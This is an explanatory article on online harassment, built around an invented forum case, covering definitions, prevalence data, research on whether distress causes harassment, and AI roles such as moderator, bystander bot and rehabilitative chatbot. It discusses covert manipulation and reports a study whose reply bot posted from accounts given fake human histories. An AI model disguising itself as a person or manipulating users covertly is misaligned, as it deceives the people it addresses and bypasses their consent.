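# Online harassment and AI: helping the people who harass, enforcing rules, and the risk of covert manipulation

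## What are the options when someone harasses another person online?

Online harassment is hostile conduct towards a person through digital services, including insults, threats, pile-ons (many people attacking one person at once) and doxxing (publishing private details such as a home address). Websites, schools and researchers have tried to stop it by punishing the harasser, relying on other people to object, or helping the harasser with whatever causes the behaviour. AI systems can now do part of the work in each approach.

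In an invented case, Colin and Ruth belong to the same model-railway forum. For three weeks Colin has answered almost everything Ruth posts with an insult. He calls her an idiot and tells other members to ignore her. Ruth has begun to post less.

The forum's moderators could remove the posts. Ruth would stop seeing them, but Colin could write another within a minute. If the moderators also sent him a notice, the removal would be a sanction, meaning a penalty for breaking a rule, and he would at least learn that the rule exists. They could instead filter his posts, hiding them or moving them down the page without telling him. This would spare Ruth the insults, but Colin wouldn't learn that he had broken a rule.

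A suspension would give Ruth a longer break if Colin stayed away, but banned users can often open new accounts (Schoenebeck, Lampe and Triệu, 2023, *Online Harassment*).

Another member could reply to Colin, saying that Ruth asked a fair question and he should leave her alone. This is bystander intervention. It is also counterspeech, a reply to a hostile post meant to change how its author or audience behaves. Ruth would see that somebody is on her side. Colin might back down, or he might turn on the bystander.

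A moderator could write to Colin privately, ask what is going on and offer him help, perhaps someone to talk to or a course in controlling anger. This root-cause approach tries to change what drives the aggression. If it worked, it would protect people on every other site Colin uses. It would also take weeks, and Ruth would keep reading his insults unless the moderators removed them.

Mediation, in which Colin and Ruth would talk through a quarrel, fits this case poorly because Ruth has not quarrelled with anyone and would be asked to spend more time with a man who insults her. Restorative justice starts from the harm Colin did. He would have to answer to Ruth for it and try to repair it, if she wanted that.

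A forum can combine these responses. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) describes an unofficial "escalation ladder" that human moderators often follow, from mild reminders through threats to discipline. People who imagine themselves as the target tend to prefer discipline. When Schoenebeck and colleagues asked 650 US adults to rate six remedies, banning the harasser and removing the content were rated highest, with almost equal scores, and a public apology came fifth.

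### Harassment, cyberbullying, hate speech and toxicity

Online harassment covers acts that vary widely in severity. Researchers have no agreed definition of it, though Schoenebeck and colleagues found aggression, intent and harm in most of the definitions they reviewed. They also asked 340 US adults to rate 11 kinds of harassment for physical, sexual and psychological harm, on a scale from 1 to 7. Insults averaged 2.4, doxxing 4.56 and the sharing of sexual photos 4.87. In another survey, people rated repeated harassment as more psychologically and sexually harmful than a single incident. Their ratings did not differ significantly between harassment by one person and harassment by a group.

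These are American ratings. In *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts*, Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues surveyed nearly 4,000 people in 14 countries and found that people elsewhere considered insults and rumours more harmful than Americans did. In most of the countries, they also favoured apologies and compensation more strongly than Americans did.

Cyberbullying is repeated online aggression among peers, and researchers have studied it mostly in school pupils. The European Commission's *Action plan against cyberbullying* (2026) defines it broadly, as conduct with the "primary intention or effect" of repeatedly humiliating, excluding or harming someone, "in particular children or young people" (quoted in EPR's *An EU Plan to End Cyberbullying*). Because the effect alone can be enough, this definition includes pupils who bully without meaning to.

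Hate speech attacks a person or group for who they are. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race and gender among the grounds, and says international law has no universal definition of hate speech.

The term "toxicity" comes from software. Perspective API, a widely used classifier built by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives a comment a toxicity score. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

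Colin's insults are toxic and count as harassment. They are not hate speech unless he attacks Ruth for a trait such as being a woman. If he politely posted her home address, that would be serious harassment, but a toxicity classifier would find little rudeness in it. A member who swears at a broken locomotive isn't harassing anyone but might still get a high toxicity score.

This is why a finding about one of these may not hold for another. A school programme works through teachers, parents and classmates who know the child, while the people running a forum may know only a username. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* that a treatment that works on trolling is unlikely to work on harassment, because different motives drive them. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *From Moderation to Mediation*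 between flame wars, in which both sides are angry and attack each other, and one-sided hate speech. A message that calms a flame war might not help Ruth.

Researchers also blur the terms when they measure. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that some used toxicity scores to answer questions about hate speech or political incivility, without mentioning the mismatch.

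### How common it is

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* reports that 24.9% of 10,593 adult internet users experienced some form of online abuse or harassment within a year. The category is broad, and the most common forms were impersonation (7.1%) and unsolicited sexual messages or images (6.3%), according to Roy Morgan (2026), which ran the fieldwork. Strangers were the most frequent culprits in these forms, but partners, former partners and relatives accounted for 15% of all incidents and 32.6% of stalking and harassment. Forum moderators can do little about a former partner who harasses someone by private message.

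Estimates of how many people have been harassed online depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2025, 20% of 7,610 US adults answered yes to YouGov's *Have you ever personally been a victim of cyberbullying* (2025). Five years earlier, the Pew Research Center asked about six behaviours, from name-calling to stalking, and 41% of US adults had experienced at least one, as The Pew Charitable Trusts reported. The surveys differ in date and sample, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But a list of behaviours helps people remember incidents, and they can report them without calling themselves victims.

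### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case for helping Colin often runs as follows. He is unhappy; if he felt better he would leave Ruth alone; and a chatbot could help him feel better at little cost, where a volunteer moderator would wear out. That reasoning contains three claims:

- Distress causes harassment.
- Relieving distress reduces harassment.
- An AI system can bring this about with the person's knowledge and consent.

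Suppose Colin's marriage ended in spring and the insults began in summer. His distress may have caused them. But heavy drinking may have caused both, or his temper may have driven away the friends he now misses. Even if distress did start the insults, something else may keep them going, such as other members laughing at them. Relieving his distress would then not stop them. If it would, a chatbot might still be unable to relieve it, or might manage only by hiding its purpose from him. Covert manipulation is influence that is hidden from a person and works by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, and success achieved that way would not support the claim about AI.

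Each claim therefore requires a different kind of study. A survey that finds unhappy people are more aggressive is relevant to the first claim. Testing the claim about relief requires an experiment that treats people's distress and then counts their aggressive acts. Supporting the claim about AI requires evidence that people who know they are talking to an AI, and have agreed to it, behave differently afterwards.

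The root-cause approach can work without easing the person's distress. A course might teach Colin to pause before he posts but leave him as lonely as before. If he then stopped harassing people, he would have improved a skill, self-control, rather than his wellbeing.

People who harass others online explain themselves in different ways. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) arranged conversations between chatbots and Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. One user wrote, "I'm lonely and have no one to talk to." Another said they "enjoy being able to vent out vitriol" from behind a keyboard.

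### Four roles for an AI system

Korre and colleagues note that there is no settled list of ways to intervene in an online discussion. One workable approach is to group interventions by whom the system addresses.

A **moderator** acts on posts and accounts, and doesn't need to talk to anyone. It scores what Colin writes, then removes it, hides it, or passes it to a person who decides what to do.

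A **replying bystander** answers the harasser publicly, where the target and others can read the reply. Hemphill and colleagues built a bot that detected personal insults on Reddit and posted one of 35 prewritten replies beneath them. The bot used accounts with ordinary usernames, and team members manually posted harmless comments from those accounts to give them a history. The system automatically enrolled users the first time it detected an insult from them.

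A **counsellor** talks with the harasser in private. A system that does this to change how the person treats others is a rehabilitative chatbot. Foote and colleagues told users that they would be talking to a chatbot about their online behaviour and went ahead only with those who agreed, so their study is a much closer test of the claim about knowledge and consent.

A **mediator** addresses both sides. Li and colleagues split the job into judgement and steering. In judgement, a language model identifies unfair claims and the points where a quarrel escalated. In steering, it writes a message to calm the participants. Another language model played the participants responding to these messages, so the results do not show how real, angry people would react.

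### How researchers measure success

The easiest method is to ask the harasser, but people can fail to do what they promise. Many of the Reddit users in the study by Foote and colleagues expressed remorse or a wish to change, but their behaviour over the following month did not differ significantly from a comparison group's.

Toxicity classifiers score the text that people post. Perspective, for example, gives each comment a number between 0 and 1. According to Hartmann and colleagues, this score measures neither how severe a comment is nor how many human judges would object to it, so a score of 0.8 does not mean a comment is twice as bad as one scored 0.4. Perspective also scores each comment without the conversation around it. If Colin wrote "Still here, Ruth?" under Ruth's posts every day, each comment would get the same score as a friendly greeting in the same words.

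The same text can get a different score later, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a standard set of texts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. If a study scored its "before" comments in spring and its "after" comments in autumn, an apparent improvement in behaviour could therefore be the result of a model update. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody can rerun the old measurements.

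Researchers can also count later removals and suspensions. These reflect decisions under a community's own rules, but they depend on what the moderators notice. These measures can also be crude. Foote and colleagues recorded whether a user had another comment removed within four weeks, so one removal counted the same as thirty.

The share of a person's comments that are insults can stay the same even when the number of insults falls. Say Colin posts 100 comments in a month, and 10 of them insult Ruth. The next month he posts 50, and 5 insult her. Ruth has received half as many insults, but a study that looked only at shares would report no change, because the share is 10% in both months.

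Studies of harassers can easily leave out the outcome that matters most to the target, which is her own experience. Foote and colleagues measured average toxicity, the share of comments scoring at least 0.5, removals, suspensions and activity. None of these measures involves asking targets whether the messages stopped or whether they feel able to post again, and a classifier's scores cannot replace their answers. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic.

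### Randomised trials, odds ratios and effect sizes

Suppose a moderator sends Colin to a counsellor after his worst week, and his next month is better. It might have been better anyway, since a worst week is unusual. A randomised trial addresses this problem by assigning people at random to a treated group or an untreated control group. The two groups then start out alike on average, bad weeks included, so a later difference between them is due to either the treatment or luck. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. A small trial can miss a real effect, so a non-significant result does not prove that the treatment failed.

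Only about 12% of the people Foote and colleagues invited took part in their study, so the results apply to harassers who are willing to talk.

When the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether a user insults anyone again, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who do it divided by the number who do not. If 20 of 100 untreated users reoffend, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. If 10 of 100 treated users reoffend, the odds are 10/90, or about 0.11. The odds ratio is 0.11/0.25, or about 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The odds ratio can mislead when the outcome is common. If reoffending falls from 80% to 67%, about a sixth fewer users reoffend, but the odds ratio is about 0.5, which can be misread as half as many.

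The usual measure for outcomes on a scale is the standardised effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary). If untreated users post 10 insults a month on average with a standard deviation of 5, and treated users post 9, the effect is 1/5, or 0.2. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 58% of treated users then post fewer insults than the average untreated user, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. A randomly chosen treated user posts fewer insults than a randomly chosen untreated user about 56% of the time.

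These percentages are only a rough guide, because counts of insults rarely follow a bell curve. Most people post few insults, and a handful post very many. An effect of 0.2 could also mean that many mild offenders improved a little while heavy offenders like Colin carried on as before.

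## Does unhappiness make people harass others?

Unhappiness can make people harass others. A bad mood makes people more likely to post something hostile, and teenagers who cyberbully others tend to report more depression. But most of the studies cannot show whether the unhappiness came before or after the aggression. Many harassers also have reasons that have little to do with unhappiness. They may enjoy it, or believe that the target deserves it.

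### Do targets turn into harassers?

One common explanation for harassment is a cycle in which people hurt others because somebody hurt them. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, identified about 651,000 accounts that had sent someone a toxic reply, and 70.6% of them had also received one. This overlap doesn't show which came first, since people who start fights get insulted back. Accounts that posted toxic comments were also much busier than others. The median one had received replies from 67 accounts, compared with 3 for other users, so it had many more chances to receive an insult.

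Researchers question the same people repeatedly to find out whether unhappiness or harassment comes first. Malamut and Salmivalli (2021), in *Rumination as a Mediator of the Prospective Association Between Victimization and Bullying*, followed 553 Finnish pupils who had been bullied at least once in third or fourth grade. The more often pupils had been bullied, the more they brooded on it in seventh grade, and this brooding predicted more bullying of others in eighth grade, whether it made them angry or sad. They also cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Walters, which found that being bullied predicts later bullying of others.

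In *From Online Aggression to Offline Silence* (2025), being a target of bullying predicted later cyberbullying (coefficient 0.20), and cyberbullying also predicted later being a target (0.25). A coefficient of 0.20 means that someone one standard deviation higher on the first measure tends to be 0.20 standard deviations higher on the second.

Results like these can mix up two questions. One is whether pupils who are often targeted are also more aggressive than other pupils. The other is whether a pupil becomes more aggressive after being targeted more than usual. Only the second would be a cycle. A boy in a rough class might give and receive insults all year, which would strengthen the correlation even if receiving them didn't cause him to give them, or the reverse.

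Camacho, Runions and colleagues (2022), in *Bullying and Cyberbullying Perpetration and Victimization*, surveyed 2,835 Spanish pupils four times over 18 months. Pupils who reported more of any one experience, whether bullying or being bullied, online or offline, also tended to report more of the others. But when the researchers compared each pupil with his or her own average, they found little evidence that being bullied led pupils to bully others. After suffering more offline bullying than usual, pupils did slightly more cyberbullying six months later (a coefficient of about 0.07), but their offline bullying did not increase. After suffering more cyberbullying than usual, they did less of both (about −0.1). The researchers suggest that these pupils had learned how it feels, or felt too helpless to retaliate, but they did not test either idea.

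So the cycle looks real but weak, at least among schoolchildren, and it may depend on where the bullying happens. *Effects of an incremental theory of personality intervention* describes a trial in which a programme for adolescents weakened the link between being a target and bullying others.

### Depression, anger and feelings that people cannot name

*Exploring the Mediating Roles of State and Trait Anxiety* summarises research finding that harassers and targets have similar levels of depression. It also describes a meta-analysis by Marciano and colleagues of 56 longitudinal studies, in which depression and anxiety predicted who would later become a target. This does not show that they predict who will harass others. In the same meta-analysis, cyberbullying others predicted later behaviour problems.

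The evidence on low self-esteem is similar. *Psycho-Social Correlates of Cyberbullying among Polish Adolescents* (Rębisz, Jasińska-Maciążek and colleagues, 2023) describes a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies that linked low self-esteem to being harassed but not to harassing others.

Anger seems a more likely cause, but the evidence is mixed. Malamut and Salmivalli cite several studies in which anger did not explain why targets of bullying go on to bully others. They note that most of these studies measured how angry people are in general, when anger about a particular wrong might matter more. Rębisz and colleagues surveyed 541 pupils aged 14 and 15 and found that those with better emotional self-control cyberbullied less often, though self-control is a skill that miserable people can also have. Rębisz and colleagues also cite a longitudinal study in which healthier ways of coping with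 anger did not reduce cyberbullying.

Alexithymia is difficulty identifying or describing one's own feelings. In *Do Emotional Components of Alexithymia Mediate the Interplay between Cyberbullying Victimization*, Wachs, Bilz and colleagues (2017) asked whether it explains why targets of cyberbullying become harassers. Among 1,549 adolescents in Germany and Thailand, targets had more of this difficulty, and those with more of it did more cyberbullying. It accounted for about a fifth of the link between being a target and being a harasser. The researchers then tested the reverse, that harassing others leads to becoming a target, and found an indirect effect of similar size (0.055, compared with 0.060). Because they surveyed the adolescents only once, their data could not show which direction was right.

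The links with depression raise the same doubts as Colin's case. The harassment may have caused the unhappiness, or something else, such as a violent home, may have caused both. Questioning the same people repeatedly helps show which came first but doesn't rule out shared causes. Questionnaires can also produce a correlation between unrelated things, because a pupil who readily admits to feeling bad may also readily admit to behaving badly. *Longitudinal Evidence on Peer Victimisation and Persistent Mental Health Outcomes in Youth*, a review of 24 studies, warns that all of these explanations remain possible even for the well-documented link between being a target and later distress.

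### What happens when researchers put people in a bad mood

An experiment can avoid these problems by changing people's mood and observing what they do. Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, paid 667 Americans to take a quiz and then discuss a news article. Half got an easy quiz. The rest got a very hard one, scored 1.9 out of 15 on average, and learned that this was well below the norm. A questionnaire confirmed that the hard quiz left people angrier and more depressed.

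Everyone then read an article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton, and had to post at least one comment. For half of the participants, the first three comments under the article were hostile. For the others they were ordinary. Two raters who did not know which group a comment came from judged whether it was offensive, irrelevant or designed to provoke anger. These are the shares of comments that met that description:

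| | Ordinary comments first | Hostile comments first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

Cheng and colleagues estimate that the hard quiz raised the odds of a disruptive comment by 89% and the hostile thread raised them by 68%. Disruptive comments were common, so these changes in odds make the effects look bigger than the changes in the percentage of comments that were disruptive.

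This is good evidence that mood can cause hostile posting. It's weaker evidence about the kind of unhappiness Colin might have, because failing a quiz is a brief annoyance and loneliness can last for years. The raters also used a broad standard that included sarcasm and off-topic remarks, which helps explain why they rated a third of the comments disruptive even under the best conditions. The thread mattered nearly as much as the mood, and a forum can clean up a thread without making anyone happier.

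Cheng and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 16.5 million comments on CNN's website. People with no earlier flags wrote 26% of the comments that other users flagged as abusive. Comments were only slightly more likely to be flagged late at night, when moods tend to be worse, than in the morning (4.3% against 4.1%).

Cheng and colleagues also tried to predict which comments would get flagged. They measured the chance that a model would score a flagged comment higher than an unflagged one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. A model using the previous comments in the discussion reached 0.74, while one using the user's overall record reached 0.66. They concluded that the situation matters more than the person. But they had left out users whom CNN had banned or whose comments had all been deleted, and character might matter most for these users.

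Other research on Reddit gives some support to each side. In *Investigating toxicity changes of cross community redditors*, about 82% of the users who posted comments were more toxic in some communities than in others. PsyPost's *Politically engaged Redditors tend to be more toxic* describes a study of 6.3 million users in which people who took part in partisan communities were also ruder in non-political ones. These findings are compatible, because someone can be ruder than other people everywhere and still behave better in a polite forum.

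### Does seeing less hostility change what people share?

If hostile comments encourage people to write more of them, showing people fewer might help. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a version of this idea on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The platform replaced the personalised feed with randomly selected posts for 2 million randomly chosen users, while another 6 million kept the usual feed. Kalra measured how often people viewed and shared toxic posts about minorities, especially Muslims.

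Over a month, people with the random feed viewed 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer. But when they saw a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it. In Kalra's model of their behaviour, cutting exposure by 1% reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%.

The change affected people differently depending on how much toxic content they had seen before. Those who had seen the most shared 34% less of it, but they also used the platform less, and in a survey they reported spending more time on other apps. Those who had seen the least saw about 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10, but did not share more of them. Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes largely determine what they share.

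This is compatible with the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Three hostile comments may persuade someone that rudeness is acceptable in the discussion they are about to join, even if a month of different videos doesn't change their opinions. Sharing a ready-made post about a minority is also different from insulting someone like Ruth.

### A few bad people, or many people on a bad day?

Kumar and colleagues followed Reddit for 18 months and counted 14 million toxic comments, all from 3.1% of the accounts. That share is low partly because they only counted comments from accounts that had posted at least one with a very high toxicity score. People who checked a sample of the comments judged 72% of them toxic.

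Kumar and colleagues had enough data to sort about half of these accounts into three groups:

| Group | Share of the accounts | Share of toxic comments | Comments by the median account | Median share that was toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 71.7% | 70% | 521 | 2.4% |
| Moderate | 24.1% | 26% | 144 | 7.2% |
| Serial | 4.3% | 3.1% | 25 | 18% |

The serial offenders were too few and posted too little to be responsible for most of the toxicity. But "occasional" is a slightly misleading name for the other group. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of about 12 toxic comments for a typical occasional offender and 4 or 5 for a typical serial offender. The occasional offenders also posted a lot of harmless comments.

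About 16,000 accounts, less than 2% of the toxic accounts, posted at least 100 toxic comments each. That adds up to at least 1.6 million toxic comments, or 11% of the total.

Most targets received abuse only once from each attacker, which fits the idea of ordinary people losing their temper. But 7.2% of targets, about 114,000 accounts, received repeated abuse from the same person. Colin's three weeks of insults are an example, and a bad day doesn't explain them well.

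### Other reasons to harass someone

Being upset may not be enough to make someone harass others. In *Do people aggress to improve their mood?*, Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips (2001) tested whether angry people lash out because they expect to feel better. They persuaded some participants that venting anger is good for you. After receiving insulting criticism, these people were more aggressive than a control group. Other participants got the same message but also took an inert pill that, they were told, would freeze their mood for about an hour. This group did not show the extra aggression.

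In-Mind's *Anger Management*, an insider's account of the research, explains that the pill made aggression seem pointless as a way to feel better. The British Psychological Society reports a similar result from a later experiment. People rejected by other players in a game took revenge with loud blasts of noise, unless they believed a pill had stopped their mood from changing. If this is right, distress causes aggression partly because people believe aggression will make them feel better. Changing that belief could help even if the distress remained.

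The belief can also be self-reinforcing. *Keep Out! Why the "Anger Room" Is Not a Good Place*, from the International Society for Research on Aggression, argues that people who feel good after acting aggressively learn to do it again. It cites a study in which the people whose heart rate fell most after an aggressive act were the most aggressive later.

Some harassers don't seem to be upset. Kumar and colleagues describe a Reddit user who insulted the same person in 20 threads for supporting Donald Trump. One of the messages began, "thanks for coming back for another ass kicking". Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research that linked trolling to sadism, meaning pleasure in other people's suffering. It isn't clear that making such people happier would lead them to treat others better.

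Others harass people to gain status. Camacho and colleagues note that targets may learn from their own harassers that bullying makes people popular. In the Polish survey, pupils with more support from their peers were more likely to cyberbully, and those who were afraid of their peers did it less often. Rębisz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that groups encourage cyberbullying. Having more friends might help a lonely harasser, depending on whether those friends found harassment funny.

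Finally, people may think that the target deserves the harassment. Blackwell, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *When Online Harassment Is Perceived as Justified*, showed 160 people an abusive tweet from "Amy" to "Sarah". Some learned nothing about Sarah, while others read that she had stolen $100 or $10,000 from an elderly couple. On a seven-point scale, the theft raised ratings of how much she deserved the tweet by 1.6 points for the smaller sum and 1.9 for the larger. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant. People who read about the theft also found the tweet more justified, but no more appropriate, so they could see it as bad behaviour and still feel that Sarah deserved it.

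In a second experiment, all 432 participants read that Sarah had stolen $1,000. Some saw only Amy's tweet, and some also saw five replies supporting it, which made no significant difference. A third group saw the five supportive replies and one that objected. Compared with people who saw the tweet alone, this group rated the abuse 0.7 points less deserved and 0.5 points less justified.

Blackwell and colleagues measured opinions, so their experiments don't show that anyone would have joined in, though a few participants said they would. Kumar and colleagues describe a real case that looks similar, in which 74 accounts posted toxic replies to a Reddit user who had expressed doubts about Covid vaccines. Some wished the user dead. Many of them probably thought they were in the right, since it's unlikely that 74 people all happened to be unhappy at the same time.

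### How much harassment would a perfect cure prevent?

Suppose that distress really does cause harassment, and that somebody invents a perfect cure for it. The share of cases that the cure would prevent is called the attributable fraction:

p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of people who are distressed. RR, the relative risk, is how many times as likely a distressed person is to harass someone as a person who isn't distressed.

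In this invented example, a forum has 1,000 members, of whom 200 (20%) are distressed. Distress doubles the risk of harassing someone, from 5% to 10%, so there are 40 harassers among the 800 members who aren't distressed and 20 among the 200 who are, or 60 in total. Curing the distress would leave everyone with a 5% risk, and the total would fall to 50. That prevents 10 of the 60 cases, or about 17%, which matches the formula's result (0.2 / 1.2).

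Curing all 20 of the distressed harassers stops only 10 of them, because the other 10 would have harassed someone anyway at the ordinary 5% risk.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If distress tripled the risk of harassing others, curing it would prevent 29% of cases. If distress raised the risk by 40%, about as much as the hard quiz raised the share of disruptive comments, the cure would prevent about 7%. If distress and harassment only shared a cause, the cure would prevent none. The formula is based on the number of harassers rather than insults, so the cure would prevent a larger share of insults if distressed harassers posted more of them than other harassers did.

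The fractions of harassment attributable to different causes can add up to more than 100%. For example, someone might post an insult only when he is in a bad mood and the thread is already hostile. Improving either would stop him, so the insult counts towards both fractions. If one cause accounted for 17% of harassment, measures against other causes could still prevent more than 83%.

People also have to accept treatment. When Foote and colleagues invited Reddit users to join their chatbot study, only about 12% agreed. If the same share of the forum's distressed members accepted the perfect cure, the number of harassers would fall from 60 to about 59.

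## Does treating distress or teaching self-control reduce aggression?

Teaching people to control their anger and impulses can reduce aggression, though results vary widely between trials. There is much less evidence that making people happier reduces it, partly because few researchers have tested that on its own. Hardly anyone has tested either approach on adults who harass others online.

A counsellor could try to improve Colin's wellbeing, perhaps by treating depression or helping him find company. She could teach him a skill such as self-control, or try to change what he believes about other people, for example that Ruth is out to humiliate him. Real programmes often combine these approaches, so it is hard to tell which part worked.

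Even if Colin became happier and insulted Ruth less, the happiness might not be the reason. Researchers investigate this with a mediation analysis. They estimate how much the treatment changed wellbeing (*a*) and how much aggression changes when wellbeing changes (*b*). The part of the treatment's effect on aggression that comes from the change in wellbeing is *a* × *b*.

Suppose a course raises wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations, and people whose wellbeing is one standard deviation higher are 0.2 standard deviations less aggressive. Wellbeing then accounts for 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations of the fall in aggression. If the total fall was 0.24, that is a quarter of it, and something else must explain the rest. The weak point is the 0.2 figure, which is only a correlation because researchers can't assign wellbeing at random the way they can assign a course.

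### Making people feel better

In *A Cyberbullying Media-Based Prevention Intervention for Adolescents on Instagram*, Kutok, Dunsiger and colleagues (2021) tested a programme that improved teenagers' wellbeing. They used Instagram advertisements to recruit 80 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had been cyberbullied in the past year. The 44 in the control group got a list of websites and phone numbers. The other 36 had a video session of 15 to 20 minutes with a research assistant, who asked about a time when someone had bullied them online and showed how their thoughts, feelings and actions had affected one another. For the next eight weeks, an app asked them every day how they felt and whether there had been any conflict online, and sent advice based on their answers.

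After 16 weeks, the app group scored 3.2 points higher than the control group on a 25-point wellbeing scale. Both groups had started at about 12. The app group also reported less stress.

The results for aggression are much less clear. Kutok and colleagues did not report whether the teenagers cyberbullied others less. In-person bullying did not change significantly, but that measure combined bullying others with being bullied. The app group reported fewer physical fights after 8 weeks, but the difference was no longer significant after 16 weeks, when the gain in wellbeing was larger. The 8-week result is also odd, because the estimated difference of 0.6 points was larger than the average score at the start, which was about 0.1.

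The trial was also too small to settle the question. As a rough rule, each of two groups needs about 16/*d*² people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. With 40 people in each group, that effect is about 0.63 standard deviations, so the researchers could easily have missed a smaller effect on bullying. They also recruited targets, so the trial was closer to treating Ruth than to treating Colin.

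Another way to relieve distress is to remove a cause of it, such as poverty. In *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) followed 999 men involved in crime in Monrovia, Liberia. The men drew lots for a course of therapy and later for $200 in cash, and about a quarter of them got only the cash. A month later, these men were about 0.6 standard deviations better off than the control group on an index that included earnings, savings and homelessness. But their antisocial behaviour was only 0.08 standard deviations lower, which was not statistically significant.

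The effect on the men's finances had disappeared within a year. By then their antisocial behaviour was slightly worse than the control group's, though this could have been chance, and their mental health was no better. Relieving poverty for a few months was therefore not enough to improve either. The experiment doesn't show how the men would have behaved if they had felt happier.

### Calming the body down

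Anger usually comes with a faster heartbeat and tense muscles, and some treatments try to reverse these changes. People practise breathing slowly, relaxing their muscles, meditating, or counting to ten before they respond.

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. On average, calming activities reduced anger, hostility and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 74% of treated people were less angry or aggressive than the average untreated person. Aggression alone fell by 0.74 standard deviations. The activities worked whether people learned them from a therapist or through a digital device.

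Activities that raise the heart rate, such as jogging or hitting a punchbag, had almost no effect on average (0.02), so telling Colin to let off steam is probably bad advice.

Calming activities did much less for people who had just been provoked, in some experiments by insulting feedback on an essay. The average effect for them was 0.22, just short of statistical significance, compared with 0.68 for everyone else. Only 18 of the 283 results in this comparison came from provoked people. If Colin meditates on Sunday, he may well feel calmer that day, but it is less certain that he will still be calm when he reads Ruth's next post on Tuesday.

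There are two other reasons for caution. Many studies measured aggression with a questionnaire that asks whether people agree with statements such as "Given enough provocation, I may hit another person". Someone who has just finished a course on staying calm can guess which answer is expected, so their score may improve even if their behaviour doesn't. The results also ranged from very large improvements to clear deterioration, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular course.

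### Learning to question the first reaction

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice their automatic thoughts, question them and practise reacting differently. Becoming a Man is a programme in Chicago schools that uses CBT with boys from neighbourhoods where violent crime is common. The boys meet in groups for an hour a week during the school day.

The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Becoming a Man* describes an exercise in which counsellors teach boys to ask, "What would a camera see?" A boy who assumes that a stranger scowling in the street is scowling at him may confront the man and end up in a fight. A camera would show the scowl but not the reason for it, which might just be a parking ticket. Colin could ask the same question about a post from Ruth that he takes as a dig at him.

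The Crime Lab tested the programme in four randomised trials. Arrests for violent crime fell by 45% in the first and 50% in the second. According to Blattman and colleagues, the effect on arrests shrank soon after the programme ended and was no longer statistically significant.

Two further trials, with other groups of pupils and in other schools, found no significant effect. The Crime Lab's technical report, *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018), describes the results of one of the four trials as mixed and those of another as apparently harmful. Across all four, with 9,804 pupils, participation reduced violent-crime arrests by 19% to 37%, depending on when the researchers measured them. Only the larger figure was statistically significant, and the Crime Lab's web page omits the smaller one.

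The researchers considered several explanations for the differing results, including the kinds of pupils and how well the staff ran the sessions, but their data did not fit the most obvious ones. Anyone who copied the programme would therefore not know which result to expect.

The therapy in Liberia was more intensive. For eight weeks, groups of 20 men met three times a week for three to four hours. Most of their leaders were former fighters or criminals, and most had completed an earlier programme themselves. They taught the men to plan ahead, to handle anger and threats, and to see themselves as ordinary members of society. The men acted out difficult situations in class, tried the skills in real life as homework, and then discussed how it had gone. The tasks got harder over time. On other days, the leaders visited the men at home or at work. The therapy cost about $189 per man to deliver.

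Ten years later, Blattman and colleagues interviewed 833 of the men, or 93% of those still known to be alive. Men who had received only therapy scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than the control group on an index of antisocial behaviour, which included drug selling, theft, fighting and carrying weapons. That difference was just short of statistical significance. Men who had received both therapy and cash scored 0.25 standard deviations lower, which was significant. Both groups reported about half as many thefts and robberies as the control group. The researchers had asked experts to predict the results, and almost all of the 30 who replied had expected therapy alone to have no effect after ten years.

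But the result most relevant to harassment is disappointing. The researchers asked 19 questions about aggressive behaviour, including yelling, cursing, bullying and losing one's temper. Both therapy groups scored only 0.06 standard deviations better than the control group, which could easily be chance, so the fall in robbery may not have come with a fall in everyday aggression.

The benefits also went almost entirely to the worst offenders. Among the quarter of the men who were most violent and criminal at the start, therapy reduced antisocial behaviour by 0.91 standard deviations on its own and by 1.25 with cash. The effect on the rest was close to zero. If the same is true of online harassment, a course would do more for Colin than for somebody who loses his temper twice a year.

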